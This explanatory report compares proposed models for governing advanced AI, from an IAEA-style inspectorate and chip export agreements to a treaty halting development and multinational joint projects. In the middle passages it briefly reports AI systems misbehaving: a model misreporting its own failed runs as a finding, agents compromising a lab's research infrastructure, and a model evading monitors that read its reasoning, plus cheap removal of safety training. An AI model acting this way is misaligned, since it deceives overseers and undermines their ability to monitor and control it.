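# Models of Global Governance for Advanced AI, and How Well Each Would Work Under Different Conditions

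## What is governed, and what would make governance effective

Global governance of advanced AI is the set of arrangements by which states, companies and international bodies decide who may build the most capable AI systems and on what terms. Most of these arrangements are still only proposals. The proposals include an international inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards, a treaty that halts development, a joint project owned by several governments, shared computing centres, companies with very wide ownership, and a standoff in which rival powers deter each other from racing ahead. Each is a governance model, meaning an arrangement that determines who may build advanced AI, who makes the rules, who checks that they are followed and who enforces them.

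Most of these proposals are about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Writers set different thresholds for both, and a proposal's thresholds affect when the governance it calls for must be operating.

### Two definitions of AGI

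The Millennium Project is an international network of futures researchers. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, with strategies as good as a person's or better. Given an objective, such a system might query databases, telephone people and rewrite its own code to gain an ability it lacked. Under this definition, the chatbots and code generators of 2024 are narrow AI.

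The philosopher William MacAskill uses a much more demanding definition in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that does essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. The Millennium Project's definition doesn't include cost. A system that could run a laboratory's software but not repair its plumbing might well meet the Millennium Project's definition but not MacAskill's.

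A third definition is between these two. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, asks in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This excludes physical work and most whole jobs. Mollick says that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" meets this definition.

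As of December 2026, AI can do a good deal of AI research under direction, but it is unreliable when left alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of that improvement may only reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, 79% on monitoring training runs, and 25% on writing the software that serves models to users. The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, grading models by hand on its own work against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*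 (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task; GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A task scored at 65% is still a failed task because a person has to find and repair the mistakes, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained of the previous models. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a discovery about the models under test.

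Even so, current models arguably already meet much of the Millennium Project's definition of AGI. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is debatable whether this amounts to a model editing its own code, since people still direct the work. But anyone who accepts this definition should want licences and inspections now, because the Millennium Project would require developers to prove a system safe before they get a licence.

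MacAskill's threshold is much further off, but there may be less time to assemble something as ambitious as a joint project than that suggests. MacAskill wants the project to hold a monopoly so that it can slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research. Such a period could begin long before AI can do plumbing more cheaply than any plumber. The share of AI research that AI can do is probably a better guide than either definition to when a joint project must be ready. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

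The definition would also have legal consequences. Under the draft treaty in the Forethought note, an expert committee could rule on whether AGI had arrived. Permanent arrangements would have to replace the interim ones within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

The Millennium Project describes superintelligence as AI that sets its own goals and acts independently of human control, in ways people cannot understand. If loss of control is part of the definition, no institution can govern superintelligence, and all governance has to happen before it exists. MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence and have member states vote on its use, which assumes people can control it. Defining superintelligence by ability alone seems right, because whether people could keep control is one of the main points in dispute.

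### The jobs of governance

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function into seven types. Most of what it covers can be grouped into six tasks.

| Job | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Gathering evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for the climate, without prescribing policy |
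| Set rules | Agreeing on what developers may do | The Millennium Project suggests a UN convention and national licences |
| Verify | Checking that developers and states keep the rules | Outside parties would make unscheduled inspections |
| Enforce | Making violations costly | Governments would intercept chips and electricity bound for serious repeat offenders |
| Build AI | Developing the systems under shared control | Forethought describes a project that hires companies and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than usual |
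| Share benefits | Giving other countries a stake in the results | The same project would reserve 10% of its equity for all countries in good standing |

Their review has a further category, stabilisation and emergency response, for bodies that step in once something has gone wrong.

These jobs depend on one another. Enforcers need inspectors to tell them whom to punish, and inspectors need rules precise enough to check compliance against. Risk assessment may not be an easy place to start. Maas and Villalobos report the researcher Huw Roberts's objection that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and that experts agree far less about some AI risks. An AI panel would also have trouble getting data, because the companies under study hold much of the evidence, whereas climate scientists can take their own measurements.

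### Effectiveness, feasibility and other tests

A governance model's effectiveness is how much it would reduce the harms it targets once adopted. Its feasibility is how likely the necessary states and companies are to adopt it in time. People arguing about AI treaties often confuse the two. Someone who says that a moratorium "would never work" may mean that countries would cheat on it, or that they would never sign it. Better inspection might reduce cheating but would do little to persuade countries to sign.

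Any comparison of governance models has to account for both how much each would reduce risk and how likely it is to be adopted. As an invented example, suppose a moratorium would remove 80% of some risk but has a 5% chance of adoption, while a licensing scheme would remove 10% and has a 50% chance. The expected reduction is 4% for the moratorium and 5% for the licensing scheme. If a modest change in political mood raised the moratorium's chance of adoption to 15%, its expected reduction would be 12%, and the order would reverse. This is a reason to work out ambitious designs even while they look hopeless. MacAskill gives a similar reason, that an event might suddenly shift political sentiment.

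There is less evidence on effectiveness than the number of proposals suggests. Maas and Villalobos leave the question of how effective each type of institution would be to further research. They also caution that founding a new institution is not necessarily easier than the alternatives, such as national laws with effects abroad, existing international law, or a wider mandate for an existing body. States have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions, and the United States has moved towards nonbinding agreements.

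Feasibility and effectiveness also conflict within a single design. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States gets 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, because it would be unlikely to join on weaker terms. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. A larger American share would make the treaty easier for the United States to accept but would weaken its check on American power.

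How quickly an institution can be set up is a separate test, because even a sound one may have nothing left to decide if it opens after AGI arrives. Small groups agree faster, which is one reason Forethought names only nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

Any body strong enough to hold back everyone else's AI could abuse that strength, so a governance model must also guard against concentrated power. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards as well as legal ones. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let whoever has them run it. MacAskill proposes splitting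 the weights only "if technically feasible", which is an important caveat.

Fairness also matters, both morally and practically, because a country that gains nothing from an arrangement has more reason to steal model weights or to race. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible route to any meaningful international control. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy, but deadlock in the Security Council could stall it.

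### Conditions that depend on the technology

The timeline is the time left until AGI. If AGI is twenty years away, an expert panel can build scientific consensus before anyone negotiates a treaty. If it arrives in 2028, governments will have to rely on existing bodies or a small coalition that can sign an agreement quickly. The Millennium Project wrote in April 2024 that many experts thought AGI could come within three to five years. MacAskill points out that a longer timeline would also give other democracies time to build up their own AI industry, so they could negotiate with Washington from a stronger position.

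Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a ten-year takeoff, inspectors could examine each generation of models and revise their rules in between. In a one-year takeoff, a three-month pause would take up a quarter of the time available, and a committee that meets twice a year would be close to useless. The evidence so far leans towards a slower takeoff but is inconclusive. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal records with AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid takeoff. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than that forecast implied. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early test results indicating that AI cannot yet do so. But a few months of one company's records cannot rule out the later acceleration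 that fast forecasts predict. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in generating ideas for much longer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

How much a governance model can achieve depends heavily on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. If alignment is easy, the main danger is what people do with AI that obeys them, and rules about ownership and control matter most. If it is very hard, even a fair and well-run joint project could build something it cannot control, and the power to stop development matters most. Recent incidents count against the view that alignment is easy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI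 shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that some training stayed paused for two weeks. OpenAI's own tests also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings don't show that alignment is unsolvable, but they make it risky to rely on a governance model that works only if alignment is easy.

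The number of capable developers determines how many parties an agreement has to bind. Mollick counted three companies at the frontier, all American, with Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, in *The twilight of the chatbots* (One Useful Thing, July 2026). The Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Regulating everyone who has a copy of the weights is much harder than regulating three companies in one country, which a single government can do. Computing power still looks concentrated. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But running a finished model is far cheaper than training one, and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling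 faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A treaty that limits large training runs may therefore control who reaches a dangerous ability first but have much less effect on who has it a year later.

How much that year matters depends on the balance between attack and defence. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. If defenders can use the same tools to find and close such holes first, the world can tolerate many holders of powerful AI. If attackers keep the advantage, a single holder outside an agreement can do great damage, and an agreement with 95% participation may give much less than 95% of the protection. The balance may differ between fields, since a software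 patch can spread in days while a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

### Conditions that depend on people

How much verification an agreement needs depends on how much the great powers trust each other, above all the United States and China. If two governments trust each other, they can rely on declarations about their largest data centres. Otherwise they will want inspectors inside, and may then fear that the inspectors are spies. Even among allies, MacAskill's kill switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has built AGI.

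Political will is the readiness of governments to make sacrifices. MacAskill argues that if US leaders think AI matters about as much as electricity did, a joint project appeals to them mostly as a way to share the expense. If they expect an intelligence explosion, with algorithms perhaps 100,000 times more efficient within a year, they will sacrifice far more, and other countries' threats to withhold chip-making equipment become more believable. MacAskill thinks the first belief is more likely but the second is better for an agreement. Some of the pressure now comes from the industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A voluntary slowdown requires each company to trust its rivals, so will inside the companies can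 only partly substitute for will in governments.

Treaty designs discuss the division of work between humans and AI less than any other condition. AI can serve a governing body as a tool that searches inspection records, as an adviser that recommends a decision, or as an administrator with delegated powers. With an off switch, for example, software could flag a violation and leave an official to decide whether to shut the system down, or it could shut the system down automatically. An automatic switch is faster and might be necessary in a fast takeoff, but a contributor to The Millennium Project warned that human error or an attacker could set it off. How well people and AI judge together is an empirical question, but how much authority people should give up also depends partly on values, and had become actively disputed by December 2026. In *AI #197* Mowshowitz opposes handing the future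 to AI, yet expects very strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists, and argues that ruling out a handover without offering an alternative is not a plan.

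## Designs based on international rules and inspection

Later designs mostly adapt or combine the seven types of institution in Maas and Villalobos's 2023 review.

| Model | Existing example | A version proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | The IPCC | Intergovernmental Panel on AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | The G7 and G20 groups of large economies | International Agency for AI, which would convene experts and develop tools |
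| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | International AI Organization, which would certify countries |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International AI Safety Agency, which would approve large training runs |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
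| International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Multilateral AGI Consortium |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

An especially large number of proposals concern enforcement, and many of them amount to "an IAEA for AI". Rule-based designs differ most in what happens to a country that ignores the rules. A scientific panel imposes no penalty, while the strictest draft treaty would permit air strikes on data centres.

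### Panels and certifiers

A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC would require the least of governments because it would set no binding rules. Scientists would assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and governments would decide for themselves how to respond. France and Canada planned such a panel in 2018, but the plan became the Global Partnership on AI. Kemp and colleagues suggested a full assessment every three years, with quicker reports on special topics. That may be often enough for climate change, but it is slow for AI, given how much OpenAI's agents improved between March and October 2026. Mulgan and colleagues proposed an observatory that would report every year and keep a standard database of AI incidents.

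A panel helps if governments disagree mainly because they lack shared facts, but it changes little if they accept the same facts and still want to get ahead of each other. Maas and Villalobos also warn that, without decisive evidence, a panel might start new disputes among AI researchers instead of settling old ones.

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization similar to the one in civil aviation, which sets standards that each country's own regulator applies to its airlines. States would agree on the AI standards, national regulators would enforce them, and the organisation would certify countries whose oversight was good enough. Countries without a certificate would face trade barriers, as would any country whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries.

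This arrangement protects trade secrets, because foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter a company's buildings. Governments that could not yet monitor their own companies could ask the organisation to do so. But the design relies on regulators to be honest about their own national champions. Its penalty, trade barriers, works only on AI that a country wants to sell, so it would do little about a dangerous model that an army or a company kept for its own use.

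### An inspectorate

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another: national regulation, an international inspectorate, an agreement on chips, and an American-led project to build AI. The inspectorate would be an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, which sends inspectors to civilian nuclear sites. It would check individual companies and their data centres, whereas Trager's organisation would check countries, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

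These designs begin with national rules. A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would notify its government and, in time, would have to show in advance that the run was acceptably safe. Governments use the number of operations as a rough guide to danger because they often can't tell what a model can do until it has been trained. Independent testers would examine the model before release, and auditors would monitor how the largest data centres used their chips.

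The agency would turn these national rules into a common standard and check that governments and companies kept it. It would start with light checks, comparing what companies had promised with what they published. Later it would use cryptographic methods to monitor chips remotely without revealing what they were computing. Inspectors would come last, and might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members use the technology in return for accepting inspection.

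Belfield answers several criticisms of the nuclear analogy. One is that states broadly agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replies that tests on successive models will supply the evidence. That seems right for dangers that a test can show, such as help with building a biological weapon, but less so for the claim that a future system would escape human control.

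Critics also say that inspectors cannot account for AI as they do for uranium, because AI is intangible. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for the training run, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. If past growth continued, the largest run in 2030 would take 2×10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people needs. Belfield also disputes the charge that the IAEA has failed, saying most assessments find that it has succeeded.

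All of this assumes that the most dangerous AI will keep coming from the largest training runs. Belfield admits that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

The agency would also probably not include China. Belfield expects its members to be the United States and its allies, because China objects to American controls on chip exports and the allies fear Chinese espionage. Such an agency could reassure the United States and South Korea about each other, but it would give them little information about Chinese developers, who are not far behind.

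### Chips in exchange for restraint

Countries need some reason to let inspectors in. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives them one, because its members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not meet the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI chips. Only countries that met the inspectorate's standards could import them in bulk.

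The exporters would decide who qualified, based on the inspectorate's evidence. Only five places matter much to the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Sellers would first number each chip and record every transfer in a registry, and random audits would follow. Later chips might have to answer a coded signal within a set time, which would reveal a chip on the wrong continent because its reply would arrive slightly late. They might also stop working unless an outside party kept renewing a digital permit. Even without such a permit, a country that broke the agreement would soon fall behind, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

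*International AI Institutions* summarises Stafford and Trager's argument for why both sides might accept a bargain of this kind. A country far behind has little hope of winning a race, so it does better by accepting a share of the leader's technology, and the leader keeps its lead. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The effect looks weaker when the follower is close, because a country a few months behind can still hope to win and may prefer to build its own chips.

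Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. China might see it as hostile, but Belfield argues that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

### Licences under the United Nations

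A United Nations agency would have a better claim to act for everyone than a club of chip exporters. Under the UN convention the Millennium Project suggests, governments would license AGI developers, and a UN agency could certify that each country's licences met the convention. The ultimate penalty would be the loss of chips and electricity. The plan depends on governments agreeing on what counts as proof of safety, which will be hard while nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

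*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty organisation under UN auspices that would enforce a worldwide moratorium on any AGI development it had not authorised. IAIGO would also coordinate an international research programme and supervise deployment so that poorer countries benefited. A General Assembly would set its direction and an Executive Council would enforce its policy. The organisation would have a scientific board and a commission on ethics and equity as well.

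Christoph's technical thresholds show how hard it is to write such a ban. Under one, a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days would count as AGI development. A petaflop-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the threshold is about 8.6×10²² FLOP. This is about 1/230 of the 2×10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. A moratorium with this threshold would cover chatbots that are several years old.

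The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out a more gradual route. Most of its contributors are Chinese researchers and companies, though a Cambridge researcher co-led it. They want the UN General Assembly to mandate a platform that would coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and oversee how countries apply them. International conventions could add binding duties over time.

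The platform would borrow from existing bodies and agreements, including scientific assessment from the IPCC, peer review from the Convention on Nuclear Safety and emergency procedures from the International Health Regulations. The emergency procedures are its strongest element, because countries would agree in advance on how to suspend risky experiments together, halt a model's deployment or freeze flows of money. The proposed penalty for ordinary violations is milder. Regular public reviews of compliance would affect a country's international reputation.

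The World Internet Conference report also blames export controls and "technological blockades" for breaking up international cooperation. This is a serious problem for Belfield's design, which is enforced mainly by the threat of withholding chips. That threat gives China less reason to join, but dropping it would remove much of the design's leverage over unwilling countries.

### A treaty that halts development

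In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty to halt the advance of general-purpose AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders have argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

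The United States and China would run the agreement together as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The core of the draft is a set of limits on training:

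| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data, uses only approved techniques and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

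These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous. People could keep using existing models, many of which have public weights, but could not train them much further.

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to place every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, in declared facilities. It would also submit a register of the chips, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

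The figure of 16 fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on realistic but optimistic assumptions, perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small company could therefore do permitted work on unregistered chips, but a forbidden training run would be very slow.

The register would cover old chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world's stock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At the price above, that is roughly 5,000 H100s. In a single cluster, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days and Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ in less than eight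 months.

A cap on computation alone would not limit AI abilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that pace, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a level that once took about 8×10²⁵. Eventually ordinary home computers would be able to reach it, and governments could hardly monitor them all. The same trend would weaken any fixed threshold, including Belfield's.

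For this reason the draft also restricts research. Governments would prohibit or closely monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips or new ways to make them. For prohibited topics, the ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

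To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they also estimate that attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000, and concede that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice.

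A country suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge a query and five days to answer it. The Council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. It could order up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Other members could restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council.

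As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. These measures would also apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment.

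These powers are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Because the Council acts by consensus, either could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. To check on the other, each would have to rely on the inspectors already at declared sites, its own intelligence services, and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

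Beyond that, each would have only its own sanctions and, ultimately, force. The military and cyber precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would risk nuclear war. The threat of force is much more believable against a smaller country.

The draft also leaves the world's AI chips intact, which shortens breakout time, or how long a country would need to gain a decisive benefit after breaking the agreement. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues judged that loss too great, since people could no longer use even safe AI. They are relying on monitoring to give enough warning.

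AI progress since the draft appeared has weakened one of its assumptions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could reasonably say that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. That is harder to say of OpenAI's current agents, which can already do a good deal of AI research under direction. Under a treaty adopted now, people could use such models to do forbidden research on permitted chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor AI use as well as training, and the draft's commentary describes monitoring use as harder and perhaps impossible.

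Whether the halt is worthwhile depends largely on how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. But they argue that without it perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these sacrifices. If alignment turned out to be easy, most of a decades-long halt would be wasted. They argue that governments would still need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, but that would justify only a much shorter pause.

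### Delay, evasion and outsiders

International inspectors have gained their powers slowly. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and acquired broader verification powers in 1997. Christoph expects IAIGO to need five to seven years to become fully operational. If work began in January 2027, IAIGO would be fully operational in January 2032 at the earliest, nearly four years after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

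Belfield accepts that the full set of institutions might take years or decades to build, but argues that they can grow out of steps governments have already taken. National regulators can test models whether or not an international agency ever follows. Scher and colleagues also propose to work in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. Their 120-day deadline for registering chips starts only when the treaty is in force, and they say the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation. These replies are convincing if AGI is ten years away, but if it is two years away, they show only that governments could have begun the process by then.

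Rules can also fail when everyone obeys them. Maas and Villalobos point to research on how states evade a treaty's obligations while keeping to its letter, and computation thresholds make this possible. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Limits on large training runs would not cover that, and neither would the draft halt, although its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, not every misuse of existing models.

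Countries outside an agreement are also a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore lets only members buy AI chips freely, which gives outsiders a reason to join, and threatens force against any outsider that tries to build superintelligence.

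Gomes doubts that withholding access works. People who cannot use supervised services turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and downloaded models, where nobody can monitor them. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced R1, a strong open-weight model, despite American export controls. Poorer countries would also bear most of the harm from exclusion. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and for many of the others, open-weight models are one of the few ways to have AI they control.

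This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions make things worse overall, because nobody knows how much dangerous activity there would have been without them. Gomes still supports international oversight. The paper recommends building safeguards into chips, which would let model weights circulate widely while an international body, similar in function to the IAEA, supervised the hardware that runs them. Older chips without such safeguards would remain in use for years, so this design would also start with a large gap in coverage.

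## Designs based on a joint project or shared computing centres

Some proposals would have governments build the most advanced AI together, or jointly control the computers it needs, rather than use inspectorates and treaties to regulate AI that others build. If nobody outside the arrangement could train such systems, the partners would have no competitors and could proceed as slowly as they liked. Most of the disagreement is over whether a joint project could achieve such a monopoly, and whether that would be desirable.

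### A CERN for AI

Governments pooled their money to build CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any university and then for any small country. Belfield sees the same cost pressure on AI. If the trends of 2024 continued, a single training run would cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster for it would cost about ten times as much.

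The phrase "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe, a public European rival to the American companies, or the only place where anyone may train a frontier model. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, supports a CERN for AI but says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". He thinks it lacks a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

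One of the more detailed plans is a European one, *Building CERN for AI*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations published in 2025. It describes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Programme directors would fund outside universities and companies, and in-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy. Two expert boards would advise on the laboratory's mission and on deploying its systems, but member countries would keep final control. The first members would be European Union countries, their close neighbours and partners such as Britain and Canada. The laboratory might produce good safety research and give Europe some independence, but it could not slow down other developers such as OpenAI, which had announced $100 billion of American data centres with its partners about a week before the plan appeared.

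The European Commission uses the name CERN more loosely. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, invoked CERN in February 2025 when announcing "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. A spokeswoman later said the reference was symbolic and the scheme was aimed at EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, so Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might be left out. Critics in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* object that the real CERN concentrates talent, money and equipment in one place. They also praise the way visiting scientists take their knowledge home, which would be a security risk in a project guarding a frontier model.

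Belfield rejects the CERN model for frontier AI for much the same reason. Particle physics has little military use, so scientists from hostile countries can work on it together. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. Allies joined the F-35 programme in tiers, and those that paid more received more technology and got the aircraft sooner.

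Belfield's AI project would start with a pilot, for which governments would promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining company projects. The clusters would be in the United States, which would provide their security. The US government would probably make the decisions, but it would consult allies and companies, and they could leave the project.

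Belfield ranks this allied project against a purely national one and a private one on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the low ranking on feasibility could matter more than the five first places. The F-35 programme is also notorious for running late and over budget.

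Allies have some bargaining power because they could threaten to build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a partnership of "bridge powers" outside the United States and China as a goal in its own right, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. Belfield considers this second-best because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

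At first, none of these projects would stop the leading companies from racing. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this its main objection. The versions that would improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. The essay recommends treaty limits followed by an inspectorate, on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research.

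There is some interest at the top of the industry in merging efforts. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) recounts that he also thought he would support a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing. That is a demanding condition, and these designs are supposed to get every company to meet it.

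### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought has the most complete rules of any joint project discussed here. It is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States held most of the votes in Intelsat but needed allied support for important decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful precedent because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, whereas CERN is scientific and the Manhattan Project was military. But AGI would have far more military importance than satellites did, so the United States might be less willing to share it.

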